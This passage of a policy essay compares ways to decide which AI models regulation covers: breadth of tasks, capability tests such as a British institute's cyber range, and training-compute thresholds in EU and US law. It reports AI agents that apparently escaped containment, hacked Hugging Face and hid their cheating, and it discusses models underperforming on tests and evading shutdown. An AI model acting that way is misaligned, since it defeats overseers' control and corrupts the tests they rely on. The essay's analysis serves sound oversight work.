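They doubt that regulators could prescribe how to build a general model, since this would require foreseeing its uses. They think performance standards mainly suit well-defined problems. Their example is a restaurant that uses a language model to take orders. A mistake there does little harm until a customer asks whether a dish contains nuts, and a standard for accurate orders would not cover that question.

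They favour management-based regulation, which requires each company to write, and keep up to date, a plan for finding, monitoring and reducing the risks of its own product. Outside auditors or government officials can inspect both the plan and how well the company carries it out. This partly answers the objection about a common purpose, because the law can require every company to look for risks without specifying what they are. The restaurant's software supplier would have to think about allergies, while a company selling a coding assistant would look for security holes.

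The approach depends on how hard companies look for risks. Coglianese and Crum argue that a company understands its product better than a regulator does, but only "assuming they have the right incentives", and they warn that companies may relax if regulators stop paying attention. A legislature would still have to decide which companies must write a plan. Breadth is therefore a better guide to the type of duty than to how demanding it should be.

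### How many tasks does a model perform?

A numerical threshold for breadth would require a way to count tasks, and the count depends on how they are divided. A model that translates between any two of 100 languages performs one task if translation counts as a single task, but 9,900 (100 × 99) if each direction between two languages counts separately. The Commission's example of a narrow model that plays "chess or video games" involves the same choice, because video games could count as one task or as hundreds that require different skills.

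In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note that a regulator has to define "tasks" and "wide range" together. It could count a few broad abilities or thousands of specific problems and reach the same result, provided it adjusted the number required. Neither way of counting is obviously correct, so the choice is partly a policy decision about which models to cover.

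*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which groups mental abilities on the basis of more than a century of research on human test results. The paper's version has ten domains, each worth 10 per cent of the total score.

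| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understand a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Remember and update a list of digits | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a recent story | 0 | 0 |
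| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Identify a rotated shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text within a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

OpenAI has since released more capable models, so the totals do not show what current AI can do. The profiles are more useful for judging the method. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none in storing new long-term memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of profile "jagged". They also warn that companies can use a model's strengths to hide its weaknesses, for example by giving it a very long document to read because it cannot remember earlier conversations.

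The total depends on decisions that a company could reasonably dispute. Recognising speech is worth four points and judging music is worth one, so dividing the auditory domain differently would change the score of a model that does only one of them well. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that a single total may mislead. A model could score 90 per cent while remembering nothing new, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition does not specify whether performing a task when prompted is enough. A company and a regulator could therefore disagree about a model that succeeds only when an expert writes it careful instructions.

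Adding up the domain scores also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory should not count as general, however good it is at mathematics. Using almost the same scores, he compared the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's ordinary average is 58 per cent and its geometric mean is 16 per cent. Fourati's preferred measure, which averages the results of a range of formulas from lenient to strict, gives 24 per cent. A law that covered models scoring at least 50 per cent would therefore cover GPT-5 if it used the ordinary average, but not if it used either of the other two measures.

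Even the 16 per cent depends on a technical choice. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaced GPT-5's zero for memory storage with one millionth of full marks. If he had used 1 per cent of full marks instead, the geometric mean would have been about 39 per cent. He is right that averages hide serious weaknesses, but a regulator would struggle to defend a legal threshold based on a score that could change so much because of a number chosen to make the arithmetic work.

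### A measure designed for the AI Act

Burden and colleagues designed their measure specifically for Article 3(63). They began with 14 abilities and kept four: finding relevant information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and forming concepts, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They left out others, such as navigation and social interaction, partly to reduce the work for developers. They accept that a different selection might be defensible.

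The test uses more than 16,000 questions, each rated for how much it demands of every ability. A model's level in an ability is the difficulty at which it answers correctly half the time. Averaging these levels gives one score, which a regulator can compare with a threshold. The results for some of the models tested, all now several generations old, show how much the choice of threshold affects which models would be regulated.

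| Model | Average score | Threshold of 3 | Threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Covered | Covered |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | Covered | Covered |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Covered | Not covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Covered | Not covered |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | Not covered | Not covered |

Burden and colleagues do not recommend a fixed threshold, but they suggest that 4 matches most people's idea of a general-purpose model and give GPT-4o as an example, although its average in their results is just below 4. A threshold of 4 would cover a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters but not a Llama model with 405 billion, so a smaller model can score higher on this measure than a much larger one. The choice of formula hardly affects these results, because these models have fairly even scores across the four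 abilities.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's score would fall below even the lower threshold, although it belongs to the family of models behind the original ChatGPT, whose popularity led legislators to regulate general-purpose AI. People used ChatGPT for a wide variety of tasks, but the test measures how difficult a question a model can answer, so a model that does many things moderately well gets a low score. The measure has to test skill to some extent, because Article 3(63) requires a model to perform its tasks "competently". But the more weight it gives to difficulty, the more it tests capability instead of breadth.

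The scale also needs to be tied to human ability for "competently" to have an ordinary meaning. Burden and colleagues suggest setting the levels so that one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3, for example. Confirming the highest levels directly would take about 100,000 volunteers, so they propose estimating them from easier questions. They also recommend controlled testing, so that developers cannot deliberately make their systems score low.

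The Commission has not adopted this test. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, the draft guidelines described benchmarks as "too immature" to classify models reliably. The final version leaves open the possibility of using them later.

### Generality as one property among three

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed regulatory tiers based on a system's autonomy, its generality, or breadth of tasks, and its intelligence, meaning how well it performs. A system weak in all three would face no special requirements. One strong in a single property would face rules based on its risk and use, and one strong in two would need an approved safety case before release. The strictest rules would begin before training and apply to systems strong in all three, which Aguirre defines as AGI.

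Autonomy is a useful addition because a chatbot that only answers questions can do less damage by itself than an equally general system that controls a company's computers. But counting the properties in which a system is strong treats those properties as interchangeable. An autonomous vacuum cleaner and a highly intelligent protein-design system might each be strong in one property, although only the second could help somebody make a toxin. Aguirre's rules for that tier would have to separate them by risk and use, so regulation would still depend largely on the criteria that breadth was meant to replace. Regulators would also need to define "strong" for each property, and generality alone is hard to measure.

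### A narrow model and a weak chatbot

The imagined biological design model, which only proposes protein sequences, would score close to zero on the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues. Yet they list "Pandemic AI", able to create dangerous new pathogens, as something that could arrive before AGI. The EU's criterion would probably not cover the model either. A lawyer might argue that it generates text, because a protein sequence is a string of letters, but the exception for narrow models would still exclude it. Training it with ten times as much compute would not bring it within the criterion, as the weather model shows. Lowering the threshold for breadth would not either, because the model performs only one task.

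Wang and colleagues describe two ways AI might contribute to a biological attack. It could help people without training make a known weapon, or help discover pathogens more lethal than any that exist. A trigger based on breadth would cover a general chatbot that can explain laboratory methods to a beginner, which is the more obvious concern in the first case, but it would miss the specialised model, which is more relevant to the second.

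A weak chatbot creates the opposite problem. Suppose a small company trains a 600-million-parameter model like the one in the Commission's example and sells it to hotels, whose staff use it to answer guests, translate menus and draft job advertisements. The model is presumed to be general-purpose because it generates text and its training took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The company could argue that the model doesn't do any of the hotels' tasks competently, but the guidelines don't say how competent a model must be to count as general-purpose.

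A trigger based on breadth of tasks covers even weak general-purpose models. That makes it over-inclusive if the aim is to find dangerous models, but less so if the aim is to inform businesses about the models they rely on. A hotel-software firm needs to know if its model mistranslates the names of allergens, and customers of a weak model may need such warnings more than customers of a better one. Documenting the model takes the provider some work, although a provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence can avoid much of it. It would be harder to justify making the provider pay experts to check whether a model that struggles to translate a menu could help to build a weapon.

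## Measured capability as the trigger

A trigger based on breadth works poorly for both the protein-design model and the hotel chatbot, because the number of tasks a model can perform is a poor guide to how dangerous any one of them is. A regulator could instead test for the dangerous ability. On a test of whether a model can help somebody make a toxin, the chatbot would probably score close to zero, while the protein model might score higher.

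### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, set in advance, at which a model needs additional safety measures. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and severity of harm. The paper's example is a rule that an AI system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

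Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a fault that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle, because they concern what society cares about and allow different dangers to be compared in the same units. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company that must stay below a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model.

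A risk model, which traces the path from an ability to a harm, connects the two. A simple one for serious cyberattacks might be

E = N × a × (p₁ − p₀),

where E is the expected number of extra attacks a year, N is the number of groups trying, a is the share of them that can use the model, and p₁ and p₀ are each group's yearly chances of success with and without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the government will accept one extra attack in ten years (E = 0.1), and that 50 groups are trying and a fifth of them can use the model. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 percentage point. If safeguards cut the share with access to a fiftieth, the limit rises to 10 points.

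A capability test gives some idea of p₁ in this formula, but not of how many groups are trying or how many can get access. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely it was to do so.

### From a feared harm to a duty

To use a capability threshold, a regulator has to name a harm, choose an ability that would make that harm possible, build a test for it, get the model's best performance on the test, compare the result with the threshold and attach a duty. For example, in December 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, published tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy.

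The harm in this case is a break-in at an organisation that has taken reasonable care over its security, and the relevant ability is carrying out the whole break-in without human help. Simple tests measure this ability badly. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute moved from public hacking puzzles, which were too simple and unrealistic, to "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to work through by itself.

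An earlier range, The Last Ones, imitated a small, weakly defended network, and its designers had deliberately left a way in. The AI Security Institute estimated that the range's 32 steps would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Zero Energy represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than the earlier range and no planted attack route, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

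Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, because a refusal does not show whether a model could have done the task.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

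An unrelated fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of ability, because a model with a success rate below 78 per cent would achieve that in fewer than one in 20 sets of twelve runs.

The threshold came from OpenAI's own policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, whose top tier is "Critical". One criterion for that tier in cybersecurity is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. OpenAI had already rated both Astra models Critical, and the institute concluded that its results supported the rating.

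The test matches the criterion closely but not perfectly. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started as intruders who already had a foothold. The results are therefore better evidence that the models can take over a network from within than that they can break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately. The network also had automated defences but no security staff watching it, and it was smaller than most company networks.

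OpenAI set the duties itself, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk cybersecurity help and reserving a more permissive version for security professionals it had vetted. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, about 85 of every 1,000 such attempts would still succeed.

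OpenAI therefore wrote the threshold, rated its own models and chose the safeguards, although the institute supplied outside evidence for the rating. A legal trigger would have to move some of those decisions to a public authority. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that decision should come before choosing the threshold.

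### High-impact capabilities in the AI Act

The EU's stricter duties for general-purpose models formally depend on capability. Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

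Article 51 calls for suitable technical methods, including benchmarks, to establish whether a model has these capabilities, but it also presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds a fixed number. The European Commission can designate other models itself or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for that decision:

- the number of parameters
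- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and how well it learns new tasks
- its reach in the European market, which the act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU use it
- the number of registered end users

Only the evaluation results measure ability directly, and the annex gives them no more weight than the rest.

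The act's definition also ranks models against one another instead of identifying a dangerous ability. Suppose a model released this year can break into hardened networks, and in two years the leading models are far more capable. A new model that only equals this year's would no longer match the most advanced ones, yet it could do just as much damage to a hospital whose security had not improved. The fixed compute presumption would probably still cover it, so the proxy would make up for a weakness in the capability test. The definition doesn't need updating as models improve, but it applies only to general-purpose models, so it leaves out the protein-design model however dangerous its proposals become.

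### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A US bill would use capability more directly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in September 2026, but it has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as artificial superintelligence if it shows, or someone could easily modify it to show, abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

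The first part sets a lower bar than the bill's title suggests. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), "superintelligence" generally means AI that surpasses human reasoning, whereas under the bill it need only match people. The summary does not state which people. A model might outperform an average adult in most subjects and still fall short of a specialist in each of them.

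The bill also bans any system that displays a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, which include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

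Sanders's office has also named the ability to subvert shutdown commands among the dangerous abilities the bill would outlaw, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these abilities, even inside a company.

Del Schlangen argued in the magazine Reason in November 2026 that the bill would outlaw models already in use. Schlangen's main evidence is a statement in the sponsors' own press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

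The criticism is largely correct. The Zero Energy results show the hacking ability clearly, at least with safeguards switched off, but the bill would have to specify whether a model "displays" a trait that its safeguards normally suppress. The trait of deceiving humans is even broader, because the bill sets no minimum and even a chatbot that can bluff in a card game has some capacity to deceive.

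The sponsors may have intended that coverage. They believe that current systems are already dangerous, and their bill would separately pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. But Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and a trait as common as deception makes that assurance hard to keep.

The penalties make the lack of a stated level more serious. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and a person up to 20 years in prison, for reckless as well as intentional violations. Heim and Koessler advised reserving heavy duties for measures that track risk closely, and a list of abilities with no tests or levels falls well short of that. Timing is also a problem, because developers can confirm that a model has a banned trait only by testing it, and by then they have already developed it and possess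 it. A workable version would need to give developers time to test a model, report the result and surrender or modify the model without committing a crime.

An earlier bill used a similar definition for a different purpose. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would set up a federal programme to assess advanced systems and plan for extreme cases, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Its definition of superintelligence requires human-level performance across most domains, long periods of autonomous operation and the potential for a system to change itself to escape human control. A vague definition does less damage in this bill because it leads first to an examination rather than a ban.

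### What a capability trigger can reach

A capability threshold applies regardless of a model's stated purpose, so it can cover the protein-design model, which falls outside both Annex III and the EU's definition of a general-purpose model. Testing whether the model's proposals would help somebody make a pathogen more harmful could bring that model under regulation without covering every other protein model. A capability threshold could also exempt the hotel chatbot from duties that only make sense for dangerous models.

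A trigger based on measured capability can also cover a frontier model that only its developer's employees use, because evaluators can test it like any other model.

An incident in July 2026 showed that such a model can do harm outside the company that made it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to an assignment. No customer had asked for this, and a trigger based on release or declared use would have come too late. The incident also shows that testing a capable model can be dangerous, so some duties, such as secure containment, have to apply before the test that triggers the rest.

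A law that covers internal models is easier to write than to enforce, because outsiders may not know that these models exist. The law would therefore have to require developers to test their strongest models and report the results, or give inspectors access. Otherwise, each developer would decide whether to test for the capability that triggers regulation.

### When a model fails a test

A success on a fair test proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators did not try hard enough. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. It called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" even for the models that succeeded.

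Tests can also miss a capability by chance. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts has a 54 per cent chance of failing 12 times in a row, so a dozen failures would not rule the capability out. A criminal could afford more attempts, since 100 runs would cost about $17,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a solve.

The software around a model also affects what it can do. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that inexpensive software overturned the consultancy's ranking of models by the threat they pose. If software that cheap can change which model looks most dangerous, a score for the model alone is a poor guide to what somebody could build with it.

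Regulators can respond by treating the two results differently. A success would trigger the duty at once, while a provider that claims to be below the threshold would have to show how much effort it had put into testing by reporting the number of runs, their cost, the tools used, and whether performance was still improving when the money ran out. A regulator could also set the legal threshold below the level it fears, so that a model that completes all but the last few steps of an attack would already count. A lower threshold makes the trigger more over-inclusive, which is tolerable if the duty is further testing but much less so if it is a ban.

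### Models that behave differently under test

Better prompting does not help if a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. The 2025 bill covers this behaviour by including the hiding of "true capabilities" in its definition of an adverse AI incident. A developer might also train a model to score low, which Burden and colleagues wanted controlled testing to prevent.

The Hugging Face incident is evidence that models do not always take tests as their supervisors intend. Axios reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking their instructions. Because they were trying to complete the assignment, this is evidence of cheating to do well rather than deliberately underperforming. A score obtained that way would overstate the skill the assignment was meant to measure, but the agents also revealed a hacking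 ability that mattered far more than that skill.

The two kinds of distortion need different precautions. Evaluators can guard against much cheating by isolating the test, as the institute did when it kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy runs, and by reading the record of the model's actions before accepting a success. Deliberate failure is harder to detect because the record may look as if the model lacks the skill. Evaluators can compare the model's results with its performance on ordinary work that uses the same skills, or train a copy on similar tasks and see whether its score rises implausibly fast. Neither check is certain to work. The objection weakens the case for clearing a model because of a low score, but it is not a reason to ignore a high score.

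### Late results and worn-out tests

A developer can test a model only once it exists. The institute finished its runs with GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November 2026, before the model's release, and OpenAI published the safety documentation on 17 November. A regulator who received the results in those four days could still have delayed the release, but someone could already have stolen the model.

Developers can get earlier warning by testing versions saved during training, and training compute can indicate which projects to watch before any test is possible. Progress may still be too sudden for these methods to work well. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never solved Zero Energy, but both Astra models solved it in every completed run. Counting only full solutions would have given no warning. Counting partial progress is better. On The Last Ones, for example, Claude Mythos Preview completed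 an average of 22 of the 32 steps, although it finished the whole attack in only 3 of 10 attempts.

Tests also become too easy. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time it was used. Before April 2025 no model could complete the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on the ExploitBench benchmark, but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with security flaws from the previous three months.

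A test that every leading model passes is less useful for ranking them, but it can still work as a regulatory threshold, which only has to separate models above a line from those below it. It stops working when the legal line is higher than its hardest task. Tests with a wide range of difficulty last longer. FrontierCyber, one such test, still has room to measure stronger models. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation.

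A statute could also name the ability, such as breaking into a hardened network without human help, and require a public body to choose the test and replace it when necessary. A new test might bring a model under regulation that the old one had cleared, so companies would lose some certainty and the body would need to give notice of changes.

### Ability and likely harm

Even a perfect capability test does not measure how likely harm is. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds that ignore likelihood can be too restrictive, since criminals may lack access to a model or potential victims may improve their defences. The Zero Energy results, for example, do not show how GPT-6.2 Astra performs with its safeguards on, or whether a security team would notice it.

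Whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off depends on the risk being regulated. Customers use the model with its safeguards, so the risk from a public release depends on how well those work. A thief who copied the model could try to remove them, and a developer's own staff may work without them, so testing with the safeguards off is right for theft and internal use. A law covering public release, theft and internal use would need results from both kinds of test.

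The same ability can prevent harm. In a two-week exercise, staff at the AI Security Institute used frontier models to search a test version of their own research platform for faults. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. A ban on every model that can hack would take this tool away from defenders too.

A capability threshold is therefore more useful for deciding who must assess a risk and restrict access than for deciding which models nobody may have. But restricting access may only delay the spread of the ability. In evaluations during 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models. It later measured a smaller gap, though it cautioned that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps in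 ability. If they do, organisations will have had only a few months to find and repair their weaknesses before the ability becomes widely available.

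## Training compute and company size as substitutes for measurement

A capability test requires a finished model and skilled evaluators, and a good test can take months to build. Legislators who wanted a trigger they could apply without testing mostly chose training compute.

Heim and Koessler list the practical advantages of using training compute. A developer has to plan and pay for compute before training starts, so it can estimate the amount in advance, and the calculation takes little work. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute was used without learning how the model works. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares most universities and start-ups.

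These advantages matter little unless compute is connected to what models can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes evidence that it is. Researchers have found "scaling laws" under which the errors in a model's predictions fall fairly smoothly as training compute rises. Practical abilities also improve, but less predictably. During the development of GPT-3, early models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Compute is therefore a reasonable guide to which models are strongest, though not to when a particular dangerous ability will appear.

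### Counting the operations

The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, which the European Commission applies to general-purpose models, also works for the higher thresholds. The 6 reflects how training works. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

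6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is more than three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ but about a third of the 10²⁶ threshold that California and New York use. To reach 10²⁶ with the same number of parameters, the developer would need to train on about 42 trillion tokens.

An inspector can check a calculation of training compute against the hardware used. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that speed, ten thousand of them would take about five weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations and about a year to reach 10²⁶. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

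Deciding which operations to include is harder. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text ("pre-training") and then improve it with further training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because the later stages usually added about 1 per cent. That reason has weakened. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, cites industry estimates that later training takes 10 to 20 per cent of the total, and many observers expected the share to grow. A model whose pre-training takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations stays below 10²⁶ if later training makes up 1 per cent of the total, but reaches about 1.1 × 10²⁶ if it makes up 20 per cent.

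California, New York and the EU all count later training. The AI Act's preamble also counts the computing used to generate synthetic data (training material that another model produces), but the two states' definitions do not mention it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to count the computing used when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, or when a developer tries a technique that fails. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, a law might have to count much of its everyday operation as training. Legislators could answer these questions, but two states with the same threshold might answer them differently, and a developer close to it would have a reason to argue for the lower count.

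### The current rules

| Rule | Training compute | Company size | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ | No test | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
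| FRONTIER Act (US House bill) | More than 10²⁶ | "Large" developers: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Not passed |

In the EU, a provider that uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train a model must notify the European Commission and meet the stricter duties for systemic risk, although it can argue that its model is an exception.

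*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, has two tiers. Anyone who has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to, is a "frontier developer". When releasing such a model, the developer must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

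A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting companies under common control. It must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

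These duties apply to the developer of the imagined frontier model that only its own employees use, if training the model takes enough compute. The law covers the developer from the start of training, and a large developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. California's law also requires breadth. A frontier model must be designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so the law doesn't cover the protein-design model, however much compute its developer uses.

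New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new definitions match California's almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026), but developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to register with an office in the Department of Financial Services, renew the registration every two years and share the cost of running the scheme. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

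Illinois became the third state with a law on frontier AI in July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modelled on the other two states' laws. According to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026), it adds a yearly audit of developers' safety practices by an independent body and takes effect in 2027.

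### Federal action

The United States had a national compute threshold for a little over a year. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the government, share safety test results and report how they protected their models. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025, and Congress has not replaced it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, it would keep the training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and define large developers by both revenue and spending. Licensed outside bodies would assess the safety plans of the very largest developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction. The bill will lapse in January 2027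 unless Congress passes it by then.

Congress could also remove the state triggers. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

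### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler advise attaching only light or provisional duties to crude proxies, and their case for compute thresholds follows the same advice. Regulators would use compute to find models that deserve a closer look and to make companies spend enough on understanding the risks. Capability tests would then determine which safeguards a model needs.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that testing every model instead of using a compute threshold would require thousands of expensive evaluations of models that almost certainly pose no danger, and that start-ups would suffer most. It proposes testing every model above a threshold for dangerous abilities and raising the threshold if the tests find none.

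California's law largely follows this division of labour. Compute and revenue determine which companies must write a safety plan, and the plan must define the levels of capability at which the company will act. But the company chooses those levels itself. Heim and Koessler's argument supports the law's initial filter, but it gives no reason to let developers alone decide what happens to the models that filter selects.

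### Smaller models and better methods

Cohere, an AI company, argued against training-compute thresholds in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Better training data, new designs and further training can all improve a model without much extra compute. In one of Cohere's examples, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters.

The example is weaker than it looks because Cohere compares numbers of parameters, and a small model can use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough text. Llama 3 was also the newer model. Transformer replies that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. Both claims can be true, since compute may rank models well within a generation but badly across generations. That is still a problem for legislators, because a compute threshold in a statute has to work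 for several generations.

The law journal article cites research estimating that improvements in algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take half as many in nine months and 10²⁵ in about two and a half years. A compute threshold might therefore cover the first model with a dangerous ability but not later models with the same ability.

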